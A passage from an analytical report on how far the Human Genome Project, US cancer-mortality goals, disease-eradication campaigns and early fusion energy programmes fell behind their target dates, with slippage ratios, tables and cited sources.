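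Much of the rest was highly repetitive, including the centromeres (the dense middle sections of chromosomes) and the short arms of five chromosomes. The machines of the time read DNA in short pieces. A piece from a much longer repeated stretch fits equally well in many places, so more machines of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, filled the remaining gaps using two newer sequencing technologies. One read about 20,000 bases at a time very accurately, and the other read more than 100,000 with more errors. They also used an unusual cell line in which the two copies of each chromosome are almost identical, so that differences between the copies would not complicate the assembly. The result added nearly 200 million bases containing 1,956 predicted genes, 99 of which probably code for proteins. The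 sequence had no gaps, but it did not include a Y chromosome because the cell line lacked one. A gapless Y sequence followed in 2023.

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 and was planned to take 15 years. It produced the 2003 sequence, which covered 92% of the genome, in 12.5 years, a slippage ratio of 0.83. The remaining 8% took another 19 years. The gapless sequence came in March 2022, 31.5 years after the start, a ratio of 2.1.

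Whether the project met its date therefore depends on when its leaders settled what "complete" meant. The 1990 plan had no exemption for difficult regions, and the Bermuda standard ruled out gaps. The October 1998 plan still aimed for a sequence without gaps but allowed those that could not be closed, as long as the centres recorded their size and position. NHGRI's *Standard Finishing Practices and Annotation of Problem Regions for the Human Genome* (2001) contains the rules the consortium approved that year for regions that the technology of the time could not handle. By the end, the target was 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome, according to DOE's *Research Goals*.

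Eric Green, then NHGRI's director, argues in Scientific American's *Completing the Human Genome Sequence (Again)* that the project's leaders never intended to continue until they had every base. He says they chose the words "essentially complete" deliberately, and that the bolder claims were "the champagne talking". This is a fair defence of the 2003 announcement, because the exemption for irreducible gaps was public more than four years before the project finished and most users got what they needed. It seems right to count the project as a success on those terms. But exempting whatever current technology cannot do makes a date much easier to meet, and the goal as worded in 1990 was met more than 16 years late.

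### Medical promises and the $1,000 genome

The project's medical promises mostly had no dates, so it is hard to judge whether they were met on time. NIH and DOE wrote in 1990 that the project would help people understand and "eventually treat" many of the more than 4,000 genetic diseases. In 2003 Collins and colleagues expected genome science to "soon begin revealing" the hereditary factors in heart disease, cancer, diabetes and schizophrenia.

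Researchers quickly learned more about the genetic causes of disease. They knew of fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 in 2003. Treatment took much longer. In 2001 Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that genetic forecasts of disease risk and drug response would reach mainstream medicine within a decade or so, but in 2010 Collins acknowledged that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Collins had helped find the gene responsible for cystic fibrosis in 1989, before the project officially began, but the first drug to correct the faulty protein did not reach patients until 2012 and suited only a small minority of them. A combination that works for most patients followed in 2019. Once researchers find a gene, they know where to look for a treatment, but they still have to work out what the gene does and find a safe drug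 that changes it, and they cannot predict how long that will take from the number of bases sequenced.

NHGRI also set target dates for making sequencing cheaper. In 2003 it called for technology that could sequence anyone's genome for less than $1,000, without saying when. In 2004, when a genome cost about $20 million, it began funding new methods, aiming for $100,000 in five years and $1,000 in ten. The average cost at the centres it funded fell below $100,000 in late 2009, roughly on time.

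The $1,000 date is harder to score because the manufacturer's and the funder's figures differ. In January 2014 the manufacturer, Illumina, announced a system that it said could sequence a genome for $1,000, but customers had to buy at least ten machines, for about $10 million. The average cost reported by the funder, NHGRI, was still around $4,000 that year and did not fall below $1,000 until 2019. The slippage ratio is therefore about 1.0 by Illumina's figure and 1.5 by NHGRI's. Both costs are for a sequence that a laboratory compares with an existing reference, not for a gapless one. When a later team tried to assemble the genomes of 65 people from end to end, it succeeded for 39% of the chromosomes, according to *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics and telomere-to-telomere genome*.

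## The War on Cancer and later dates for cutting cancer deaths

The target of curing cancer by 1976, the two-hundredth anniversary of American independence, came from campaigners and Congress. President Richard Nixon is often remembered as having declared war on cancer in 1971 and promised a cure by that date, but he did not repeat it, and it was not in the law he signed. American health bodies have since set several more dates, mostly for halving the cancer death rate. They have missed every ambitious target that has come due, although the death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991.

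### Who promised a cure by 1976

The philanthropist Mary Lasker, who had long lobbied for medical research, led the campaign. According to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the 1971 law, she drew on a book by the physician Solomon Garb, who wanted a cure to become a national goal, as spaceflight had. On 9 December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which she had helped to form, took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". The committee quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, as saying "We are so close to a cure for cancer", and asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?"

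The campaigners knew a cure was far off. They acknowledged in the advertisement that drugs could cure only 4 of about 200 types of cancer. Their memo, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, proposed 1976 as a national goal but conceded that cancer is a group of diseases and that drugs brought only temporary remission in the deadliest ones.

Congress adopted their date in 1970, when both chambers unanimously passed a resolution calling the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Rettig notes that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the American Cancer Society or the wider scientific community publicly objected. The Senate also appointed a panel of consultants, whose report replaced the date with "at the earliest possible time". The specialist newsletter article *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached* (The Cancer Letter, 1984)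 states that no House or Senate bill or committee report ever predicted a cure by 1976. That is hard to reconcile with the 1970 resolution, which set 1976 as a goal even if it did not predict a cure by then.

Nixon promised money and organisation for cancer research. In January 1971 he asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cure, and compared the task to splitting the atom and reaching the Moon. In his *Remarks About a Proposed National Cancer Program* (1971), he said that a cure might not come quickly, but that the search would not fail for lack of money. In a written *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), issued the same day, he told Americans to expect a wait "of unknown and possibly anguishing duration". When he signed the law that December, he said in his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* (1971) that the rate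 of progress in medical research "cannot be predicted with confidence".

*The National Cancer Act of 1971* (U.S. Congress, 1971) sets no date for a cure and no target for reducing deaths. Its stated purpose is "to advance the national effort against cancer". It authorised $400 million for NCI's main programme in the first year, rising to $600 million in the third, and 15 new research and treatment centres. A count of dated goals should therefore leave out the Act and include the 1970 resolution as a miss.

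### What scientists told Congress

At a Senate hearing in March 1971, Senator Claiborne Pell asked whether an Apollo-scale effort started ten years earlier would have conquered cancer by then. Robert Marston, the director of NIH, answered "absolutely no", because "we would have put the money in the wrong areas". John Cooper, who led the Association of American Medical Colleges, told the senators that cancer researchers lacked the kind of understanding that had made the space programme and the atomic bomb possible.

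Both men had an institutional reason to be cautious, because the bill before the committee would have moved NCI out of NIH into a separate agency modelled on NASA, and they opposed the move. But Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher whom the campaigners' memo had proposed for their commission, was just as doubtful. In Time's *The Politics of Cancer* (1971), he compared curing cancer at that point to trying to land on the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of motion".

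Other researchers were much more hopeful. Farber testified that the goal was realistic and that the right effort would make "vast inroads" in a relatively short time. James Holland, president of the American Association for Cancer Research, listed reasons for optimism, including 32 useful drugs and the discovery that viruses cause cancer in many animals. He expected definite proof soon that viruses also caused certain human cancers.

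The hearings did little to settle who was right. According to Rettig, many knowledgeable scientists privately doubted that there were major new opportunities in cancer research, but the bill's opponents criticised only the proposal for a separate agency. They had little reason to argue against more money for research.

The virus work was a good test of Marston's answer. Congress had raised NCI's budget for fiscal 1971 by about $50 million, and *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971) reported that most of the increase was for finding human cancer viruses. Holland was right that some exist. Viruses cause nearly all cervical cancers, for example, and many liver cancers. But most cancers in the United States have other causes, so virus research, the most promising lead in 1971, could not have produced a general cure, however much Congress spent on it.

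### Halving the death rate by 2000

In 1984 NCI set a goal that was much easier to measure, which was to cut the age-adjusted cancer death rate (the rate after removing the effect of an ageing population) from 168 per 100,000 people in 1980 to 84 in 2000. Planners expected 15 percentage points of this 50% cut to come from less smoking, 5 from better diets, and 30 from better treatment. They assumed no breakthroughs, only wider use of what doctors already knew and steady gains in treatment. But the death rate was still rising, and to halve in the remaining 16 years it had to fall by more than 4% a year.

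A year later NCI changed the baseline. The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report* (1985) describes the goal as a 50% cut from the rate then projected for 2000. This was an easier target because the projections allowed for further growth in lung cancer. But the Association of Community Cancer Centers (ACCC) still described the goal as half the 1980 level in *The Next Fifteen Years* (1986).

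NCI missed the goal on both definitions. The cancer death rate fell 4%, from 207.9 in 1980 to 199.6 in 2000. These figures use the age adjustment that statisticians have since adopted, which gives higher rates. NCI had projected 575,000 cancer deaths in 2000 if nothing changed, and about half that if it met the goal. About 553,000 Americans died of cancer that year, about 4% fewer than the no-change projection.

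Several of the steps in the plan also ran late. NCI wanted adult smoking to fall from about 34% in 1983 to 15% or less by 2000, but it was still about 23% in 2000 and did not approach 15% until around 2015. In 1989, Vincent DeVita, who had been NCI's director when it set the main goal, still predicted that within ten years scientists would learn everything necessary for controlling cancer (*'War on Cancer' Strategy Challenged by Critics*, Los Angeles Times). According to *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control* (Friedman, 2009), it was apparent by the mid-1990s that the country would miss the main goal.

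The programme's defenders often preferred to cite survival. In 1984 The Cancer Letter treated a rise in survival from about 40% to 50% of patients during the 1970s as proof that the 1971 Act had worked. Bailar (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, explains why this measure can mislead. Suppose 50 of 100 patients survive, and doctors then start to diagnose another 25 people whose tumours would never have harmed them. Survival rises from 50% to 60%, though the same number of people die. The death rate is therefore a better measure of whether a goal has been met.

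### The later goals

In 1996 the American Cancer Society called for a 50% cut in the death rate between 1990 and 2015. Its published evaluation found a fall of 26%, or 32% for men and 22% for women. The results varied a great deal between cancers:

| Cancer | Change in men's death rate, 1990–2015 | Change in women's death rate, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate | −53% | |
| Breast | | −39% |
| Colorectal | −47% | −44% |
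| Lung | −45% | −8% |
| All others | −13% | −17% |

In 2003, NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, said the institute would aim to eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015, a far more ambitious goal than the society's for the same year. He said this did not require curing every cancer, because doctors could turn some into chronic conditions that patients lived with. About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

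President Joe Biden set the current goal in February 2022, when he relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, which he had led as vice president in 2016. It aims to cut the cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years. The American Cancer Society had also aimed to halve the rate over 25 years, from 1990 to 2015.

To meet the Moonshot target of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years, the United States would need to cut the rate by 2.7% a year. The rate fell by about 1.4% a year between 2015 and 2023, from 158.5 to 141.8. At that pace it would be about 30% lower after 25 years, and halving it would take about 50. Using a different method, *Shooting for the Moon* (Banik, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that current measures could prevent around 30% of cancer deaths in Canada by 2050. The Moonshot target therefore depends on faster progress than the United States has sustained so far. Progress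 could speed up, particularly if AI accelerates drug discovery, but past trends do not support that expectation.

The government has done better with small targets. Healthy People, its series of ten-year health plans, called for a cancer death rate of no more than 130 by 2000. The 1987 rate was about 133 under the older age adjustment used for that target. The country met the target in 1995, five years early, according to the Healthy People 2000 progress review. A later edition aimed to cut death rates for selected cancers by 10% to 15% between 2007 and 2020. *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality* (Weir, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) predicted that death rates would fall enough to meet many of these targets.

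| Goal | Set in | Baseline | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer (Congress) | 1970 | none | 1976 | missed |
| Halve the death rate (NCI) | 1984 | 1980 | 2000 | down 4% |
| Death rate of 130 or less (Healthy People) | 1990 | about 133 in 1987 | 2000 | met in 1995 |
| Halve the death rate (American Cancer Society) | 1996 | 1990 | 2015 | down 26% |
| End suffering and death from cancer (NCI director) | 2003 | none | 2015 | about 596,000 deaths that year |
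| Halve the death rate (Cancer Moonshot) | 2022 | 2022 | 2047 | not yet due |

Strictly counted, all four of the ambitious goals that have come due were missed, but the American Cancer Society got just over half of the reduction it wanted, while NCI got about a twelfth. A numerical goal can be partly achieved, unlike the goal of a cure by 1976. A 26% fall is still a miss for someone who needs the full result by the date, but it matters a great deal when judging whether the effort was worthwhile. The American Cancer Society estimated in 2026 that the fall in the death rate since its 1991 peak had prevented 4.8 million deaths by 2023.

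### Why deaths fell without a general cure

For the first two decades after the Act, the death rate rose. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, found that the rate for men went from 249.3 in 1970 to 279.8 in 1990, then fell to 221.1 in 2006. That is a drop of 21% from the peak but only 11% from 1970, so the choice of baseline nearly doubles the apparent progress. (The American Cancer Society's baseline, 1990, was almost exactly the peak.)

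Much of both the rise and the fall in cancer deaths came from changes in smoking. Men had taken up cigarettes in large numbers earlier in the century, and lung cancer develops over decades. Women took them up later, which is why their lung cancer deaths had hardly fallen by 2015. Adult smoking dropped from 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, and deaths fell after a long delay. The fall in smoking-related deaths didn't require any discovery made after 1971. McKenzie's report already called lung cancer largely preventable, and the Senate's consultants had estimated that ending smoking would eliminate 15% of cancer deaths.

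Researchers led by NCI estimated in 2024 that prevention, screening and better treatment had averted 5.9 million deaths from lung, breast, colorectal, prostate and cervical cancer between 1975 and 2020. They attributed about 80% of these to prevention and screening, including almost 3.5 million to reduced smoking alone. For breast cancer, though, better treatment accounted for about three quarters of the deaths averted. Good prevention or screening exists for all five cancers, so the 80% figure is probably too high for cancer as a whole.

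Treatment produced cures for some cancers. Sporn (1996, *The war on cancer*) lists acute lymphocytic leukaemia and other childhood cancers, Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer among the triumphs, but says too many adults still died of the common cancers. Childhood cancers cause well under 1% of cancer deaths, so curing all of them would barely change the overall cancer death rate.

A cure for one cancer often does little for another because different genetic damage causes them. Cells within a single tumour also differ, and a drug that kills most of them can leave resistant ones that regrow the tumour. NCI acknowledges in *The 1971 National Cancer Act* that the biology of the more than 100 types of cancer proved far more complex than people had imagined in 1971.

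### Whether the research paid off anyway

Defenders of the Act argue that its main benefit was knowledge. In *The 20th anniversary of the National Cancer Act of 1971*, Edward Kennedy, who sponsored the original Senate bill, recalls that NCI's annual budget grew from under $200 million to $1 billion in a decade. (Consumer prices more than doubled over the same period, so the real increase was much smaller.) The former NCI directors Rauscher and Upton also point to what researchers learned, and Rauscher singles out the discovery of oncogenes, which are genes that can make a cell cancerous.

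The best evidence for this defence comes from the search for cancer viruses. In 1976 a team led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus reported that the cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus was closely related to DNA in healthy birds. Biologists later showed that many human cancers begin with damage to the cell's own growth genes. Drug developers could then target the proteins those genes make. Imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001, blocks the abnormal protein behind chronic myeloid leukaemia. Five-year survival for that disease has risen from about 22% in the mid-1970s to about 70%.

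It is harder to show that the Act was responsible. Kennedy and the former directors were defending their own programme, and nobody knows how much of this biology NIH would have funded anyway. Opponents of a separate cancer agency had also wanted more basic research. The extra money very likely brought some discoveries forward, but we have no good way to tell by how many years.

The benefits for patients were also slow to arrive. Twenty-five years after the Act, Sporn wrote that advances in the molecular biology of cancer had yet to affect death rates. They have since lowered them, even for lung cancer. Between 2013 and 2016, as drugs aimed at specific mutations came into wider use, American men's death rate from the most common type of lung cancer fell by about 6% a year. New cases were falling only half as fast, so reduced smoking cannot explain the whole decline.

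## Target dates for eradicating smallpox, malaria and polio

An eradication campaign that falls short can lose its progress, because an infectious disease that has fallen by 99% can come back. By contrast, a country that aims to halve its cancer death rate and cuts it by a quarter keeps that benefit. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), has called for the eradication of several human diseases. Only smallpox has been eradicated, ten months later than planned.

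### Eradication, elimination and control

*Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* (Bhatia, Enoch and colleagues, 2019) defines the three terms that public health officials use for these goals. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level, and it needs continued work. Elimination means ending transmission in one region, though health workers there may still have to stop the disease from returning. Eradication means ending transmission permanently and everywhere.

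Eliminating a disease "as a public health problem" only means reducing cases below an agreed level. In 1991 the World Health Assembly set this goal for leprosy, aiming for fewer than one case per 10,000 people by 2000. WHO announced that the world had met the target on time. But WHO counted only patients registered for treatment, and it had shortened the treatment, so people left the register sooner. In 2015 India alone reported 127,326 new cases.

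### Smallpox

The World Health Assembly first adopted a smallpox programme in 1959. The plan was for each country to end transmission by vaccinating 80% of its people over four or five years. The programme got little money. In 1966 the Assembly approved an intensified version with a ten-year goal, and the budget passed by two votes. Work began in January 1967, so the target was the end of 1976.

Smallpox was then endemic in 40 countries, according to *A Risk Management Approach to Global Pandemics of Infectious Disease*, and a single dose of vaccine protected people for up to 30 years. Freeze-dried vaccine lasted for weeks in tropical heat. In 1968, vaccinators began using a cheap forked needle that let them vaccinate about four times as many people with each vial.

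The biggest improvement was in how vaccinators used these tools. In eastern Nigeria in December 1966, the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so his team looked for infected villages and vaccinated the people around each case. The outbreak died out even though most of the region remained unvaccinated. This worked because people with smallpox rarely infect others before they feel ill, and the vaccine can still prevent the disease a few days after exposure. The programme gradually moved from mass vaccination to this method, known as surveillance and containment. In India, where outbreaks continued despite high vaccination rates, workers searched for cases house by house and found the last one in 1975.

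The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who developed the rash in October 1977. This was ten months after the target date, which gives a slippage ratio of 1.08. On a strict count the programme missed its target, although so short a delay would matter little to anyone who wanted smallpox gone. If we instead start from 1959 and treat five years as the original schedule, the ratio is about 3.7.

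### Malaria

In 1955 the World Health Assembly launched the Global Malaria Eradication Programme, which relied on the insecticide DDT. For six months or more after it was sprayed on the inside walls of houses, DDT killed the mosquitoes that rested there. Most malaria infections die out within about three years, even without treatment. So if spraying stopped transmission for that long, the parasite would disappear from the population and the spraying could end.

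The target date for malaria was less definite than the one for smallpox. *Analysing malaria events from 1840 to 2020* reports that the 1955 resolution called for eradication within five years, excluding Africa. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) quotes a UNICEF official who expected each country to need four or five years of campaigning and then three of consolidation. On that schedule, a country that started in 1955 would have finished by 1963.

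Many places came close. Brazil's cases fell from 6 million to 37,000, according to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*, and *The Global Health System* credits the programme with considerable success in 25 countries, most of them relatively rich or islands. But mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, and some in southern Mexico avoided the sprayed walls. In 1960 researchers confirmed that malaria parasites had become resistant to chloroquine, the main drug. Unlike building a rocket engine, eradicating malaria got harder with delay, because every year of spraying favoured the mosquitoes that could survive it.

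The programme also lost a major funder in 1963, when the United States, which had provided more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing. Sri Lanka, which had trained malaria specialists from other countries, recorded 17 cases that year and more than half a million in 1969. Nájera and colleagues note that the country's surveillance system had not responded to four years of clear deterioration. In 1969 the Assembly accepted that eradication was not feasible in some areas in the short term and recommended control there. This report therefore counts the programme as abandoned and gives it no slippage ratio.

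Later malaria goals mostly aimed at reductions. Bhatia and colleagues report that the rate of new cases fell by 37% and the death rate by 60% between 2000 and 2015. That met the United Nations goal of starting to reverse the disease by 2015, but missed two other goals for that year, the World Health Assembly's goal of cutting the burden by 75% and another of bringing deaths near zero. WHO's current strategy aims to cut case and death rates among people at risk from 2015 levels by 75% by 2025 and 90% by 2030. In December 2025 WHO estimated that there were 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, and that the case rate was slightly higher than in 2015. WHO also picked 21 countries that it thought could eliminate malaria by 2020, and eight of them reported no local cases that year.

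### Polio

In May 1988 the Assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. There were an estimated 350,000 cases that year, and the virus was endemic in 125 countries. Pakistan alone had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s, according to Outbreak News Today's *Afghanistan reports 4 more wild poliovirus* (2026). The oral vaccine was cheap, and volunteers could give it as drops. In 1985 the countries of the Americas had already set themselves a target of 1990, and they had their last case in August 1991.

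By 2000 the world was down to 719 confirmed cases of wild polio. One of the three types of wild virus, type 2, had disappeared the year before, and type 3 followed in 2012. Type 1 still circulates, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, has replaced its target date again and again:

| Plan | Target for wild polio |
|---|---|
| 1988 resolution | eradicate by 2000 |
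| 2001–2005 | certify eradication by 2005 |
| 2004–2008 | certify by 2008 |
| 2010–2012 | stop transmission by end of 2012 |
| 2013–2018 | stop transmission by end of 2014, certify by 2018 |
| 2019–2023 | certify by 2023 |
| 2022–2026 | stop transmission by end of 2023, certify by 2026 |
| 2024 extension | certify by end of 2027 |

In the latest change, GPEI (2024) moved the certification date to the end of 2027. Between 1988 and 2024 the target slipped by 27 years, or about nine months per year, slightly faster than the target date for the Artemis landing. If it kept slipping at that rate, certification would come around 2036. Measured against the 2000 date, the slippage ratio is already 3.1.

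The 2027 date is almost impossible to meet, because the virus is still spreading and independent commissions have normally waited about three years after the last detection before certifying a region. Afghanistan had recorded 42 cases by 23 October 2026, twice its total for all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Afghan officials blamed the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan has improved, with 11 cases by the end of November, compared with 31 in 2025 (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). By early December the two countries had about 60 cases between them (Rahmati, *Afghanistan and Pakistan Record 60 Polio Cases in 2026*, 2026).

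Oral polio vaccine now causes more polio than the wild virus does. It contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children pass on. This does little harm where most children are vaccinated, but where many are not, the virus can circulate for months and regain the ability to paralyse. In the first months of 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) listed 66 cases from vaccine-derived virus and 7 from wild virus. South Sudan had 27 vaccine-derived cases by late November, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026).

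The target for type 2 vaccine-derived virus, the most common kind, has also slipped. In January 2023 the aim was to stop outbreaks by the end of that year, according to WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023). In July 2024 the aim was to stop them and certify elimination by 2028, according to WHO's *Statement of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024). The target date has since moved to 2029.

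### Guinea worm and the overall count

Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch from drinking water and that emerges through the skin about a year later. There is no vaccine or drug, so the campaign depends on filtering water and keeping infected people out of ponds. In 1991 the Assembly set 1995 as the target date for eradication. Later targets were 2009, 2015 and 2020, and the current one is 2030. Cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024, but since 2012 health workers in Chad have found the worm in large numbers of dogs.

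| Disease | Goal set | First date | Main tool at the start | Result | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 1966 | end of 1976 | stable one-dose vaccine | last natural case October 1977 | 1.08 |
| Malaria | 1955 | about 1963 | DDT | abandoned in 1969 | none |
| Polio | 1988 | end of 2000 | oral vaccine | about 60 wild cases in 2026 | 3.1 so far |
| Guinea worm | 1991 | end of 1995 | water filters | 15 human cases in 2024 | 7.7 so far |

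None of the four campaigns met its first target date. Besides smallpox, the only disease people have eradicated is rinderpest, a cattle plague. A United Nations programme launched in 1994 aimed to have the world declared free of it by 2010. The last known outbreak was in 2001, nine years before the target, but the declaration came in 2011, a year after it.

### Why the last cases take longest

Between 1988 and 2000, polio cases fell by about 40% a year. (The 1988 figure is an estimate and the 2000 figure covers only confirmed cases, so the true fall was somewhat slower.) At that rate the last case would have come around 2013, but there were 416 wild cases that year. The count later dropped much further but has never reached zero, as the figures below show. Those for 2018 to 2025 are from WHO (2026).

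| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 22 | 33 | 176 | 140 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 99 | 52 | about 60 |

Polio vaccinators have to keep reaching nearly every child even when few cases remain, because new children are born every day and the virus can return wherever enough of them are unprotected. Pakistan's December 2026 campaign is meant to cover more than 45 million children, or about four million for each case the country had reported that year.

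*The economics of malaria control and elimination* puts the cost of finishing polio at $18 million per case averted, based on spending of $0.5 billion in a year with 27 cases. But this divides the spending by the cases that still occurred, not the cases it prevented. It may have prevented a great many, so the true cost per case averted was much lower. The calculation still shows why the last stage of eradication looks like poor value to anyone who compares the budget with the number of sick children.

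The remaining cases are also in the hardest places, because the campaign has already succeeded in the easier ones. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination amid rumours that it caused infertility, and the virus spread to about 20 countries that had been free of it. Militants in Pakistan have killed vaccinators and the police guarding them. The Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan for years. More vaccine does not solve any of these problems, and a campaign's average speed in the first hundred countries is little help in predicting how long the last two will take.

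Most of the remaining infections go unnoticed, because only about one in 200 people infected with type 1 polio is paralysed. The six cases in 2021 therefore probably meant more than a thousand infections. Paralysis can take up to three weeks to appear and laboratory confirmation takes several more, so even paralytic cases are recorded late. In 2016 Nigeria found wild polio after two years without a case, and genetic analysis suggested that the virus had been circulating undetected for about five years. In the last week of November 2026, GPEI reported no new wild polio cases from Pakistan, but it did report the virus in two sewage samples.

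Finally, support fades as a disease becomes rare. Parents who have never seen polio have less reason to vaccinate, and governments have other diseases to pay for. Bhatia and colleagues note that the malaria programme's high spending became hard to defend once there was little malaria left. *Polio health economics* describes chronic funding gaps in the polio campaign before 2012, a period when GPEI drew up short-term budgets based on what it expected donors to give.

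When vaccination is interrupted, wild polio cases can rise again, as they did from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024. The Human Genome Project also had a long final stage, but delays there did not undo the 92% of the genome it had already sequenced.

### Whether planners could have foreseen the outcomes

Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, so searchers could find the cases. It had no animal host from which it could return. One dose of vaccine gave long protection, and the vaccine survived without refrigeration.

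Polio has no animal host either, but most infections cause no symptoms, and children need several doses of a vaccine that has to stay cold. Malaria had no vaccine, and people can carry the parasite without feeling ill. One species of the parasite can also lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse months later.

In a simple model, transmission dies out once more than 1 − 1/R of people are immune, where R is the number of people one case would infect in a population with no immunity. For smallpox, R was roughly 5, so about 80% of people had to be immune. For polio, R can be 10 or more in crowded places with poor sanitation, so at least 90% have to be immune there. For malaria, the same formula gives the share of transmission that spraying and treatment have to prevent. Estimates of R in parts of Africa exceed 100, which puts that share above 99%.

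Planners knew most of the relevant biology when they set the dates, although they did not have these estimates for malaria. Researchers had found DDT resistance in Greek mosquitoes in 1951, four years before the malaria programme began, and the programme's supporters used the resistance as a reason to hurry. Delegates objected in 1955 that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. Polio researchers knew about silent infections by the 1950s, and by the 1970s they had evidence that the oral vaccine worked less well in poor tropical countries.

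The programmes also met problems they had not foreseen. Scientists did not recognise that vaccine-derived poliovirus could cause outbreaks until 2000, the target year for eradicating polio. In 1991, nobody setting a target date for eradicating Guinea worm expected to have to control infections in dogs.

The facts known at the time were enough to put the diseases in the correct order, with smallpox first and malaria last, but not to give good dates. Not all experts interpreted those facts correctly. After the trouble with malaria, many of them, including WHO's director-general, doubted that any disease could be eradicated, and the smallpox programme nearly failed to get its budget. It is also easier to identify the decisive biological facts now that we know which campaign succeeded.

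The planners' more avoidable mistake was to extrapolate from places where conditions were favourable. Nájera and colleagues say the malaria planners exaggerated what early local successes proved, since those successes covered very few of the conditions in which malaria spreads. Polio planners set their date after rapid progress in the Americas, where health services were generally stronger than in the countries where polio proved hardest to eradicate.

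### Whether the dates raise money or waste it

Supporters of eradication dates argue that governments and donors will pay to end a disease but not to fight it indefinitely. Polio offers some support for this. *Polio by the Numbers* (Badizadegan, Kalkowska and Thompson, 2022) estimates that GPEI has prevented 2.5 to 6 million more cases of paralysis since 1988 than ordinary use of the vaccine would have, even though its eradication goal is 26 years overdue. But the estimate is for the whole programme and does not show how much of the money came because there was a date.

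Critics of the polio campaign think the money could do more elsewhere. In 2006 Isao Arita and Frank Fenner, who had both helped to eradicate smallpox, co-wrote an article in *Science* that asked whether WHO should continue trying to eradicate polio and answered "No". *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* summarises the critics' argument that poor countries, even with donor support, had to put great effort into the campaign at the expense of other health work. The critics wanted to fold polio into general vaccination programmes once yearly cases fell to 500 or fewer, a level reached in 2012.

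GPEI responds that polio cases would not stay at 500, and has warned that giving up on eradication could lead to 200,000 a year within a decade. GPEI is defending its own programme, but Sri Lanka's malaria epidemic shows that such a rebound is possible. Control also has to be funded indefinitely.

Donors have been more patient with polio than they were with malaria. Even after the missed dates, they had committed $4.5 billion of the $6.9 billion GPEI says it needs for 2022 to 2029. The malaria programme's failure did more lasting damage because its managers had assumed they already knew enough. They discouraged local changes to the plan and treated further research as unnecessary. Scientists stopped training in malaria because the disease seemed about to disappear, so fewer people were left to look for replacements when DDT and chloroquine began to fail.

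## Fusion energy's receding dates

Some target dates for fusion power have slipped by more than a year for every year that passed, compared with about nine months for polio eradication. Fusion was therefore further away after a decade of work than at the start. Physicists joke that fusion is always thirty years away, and the official record is nearly that bad. Congress never gave the people who set the early dates the money they had asked for, which partly excuses them.

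### Breakeven, net electricity and a commercial plant

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so a reactor has to heat the fuel to around 100 million degrees and keep it dense enough for long enough. Most projects hold the fuel in place with magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others crush a small pellet of fuel with lasers.

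The first milestone is scientific breakeven, when the fuel releases as much fusion energy as the machine used to heat it. The gain is the energy released divided by the heating energy, so breakeven is a gain of 1. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, put the best tokamak gain at about 0.6 and the gain a power plant needs at more than 10. The next milestone is net electricity, when a plant generates more electricity than it uses. A commercial plant must also run reliably and sell its power at a competitive price.

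A machine can produce more fusion power than the heating power it receives and still be far from generating net electricity. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. But according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run, and it will not generate any. Turbines that converted 40% of its fusion power into electricity would produce 200 megawatts, less than the machine uses.

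### American target dates

In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American fusion research, aimed to show within about 11 years that fusion was feasible. By 1971 it was telling Congress that it could do so by 1980 with adequate funding.

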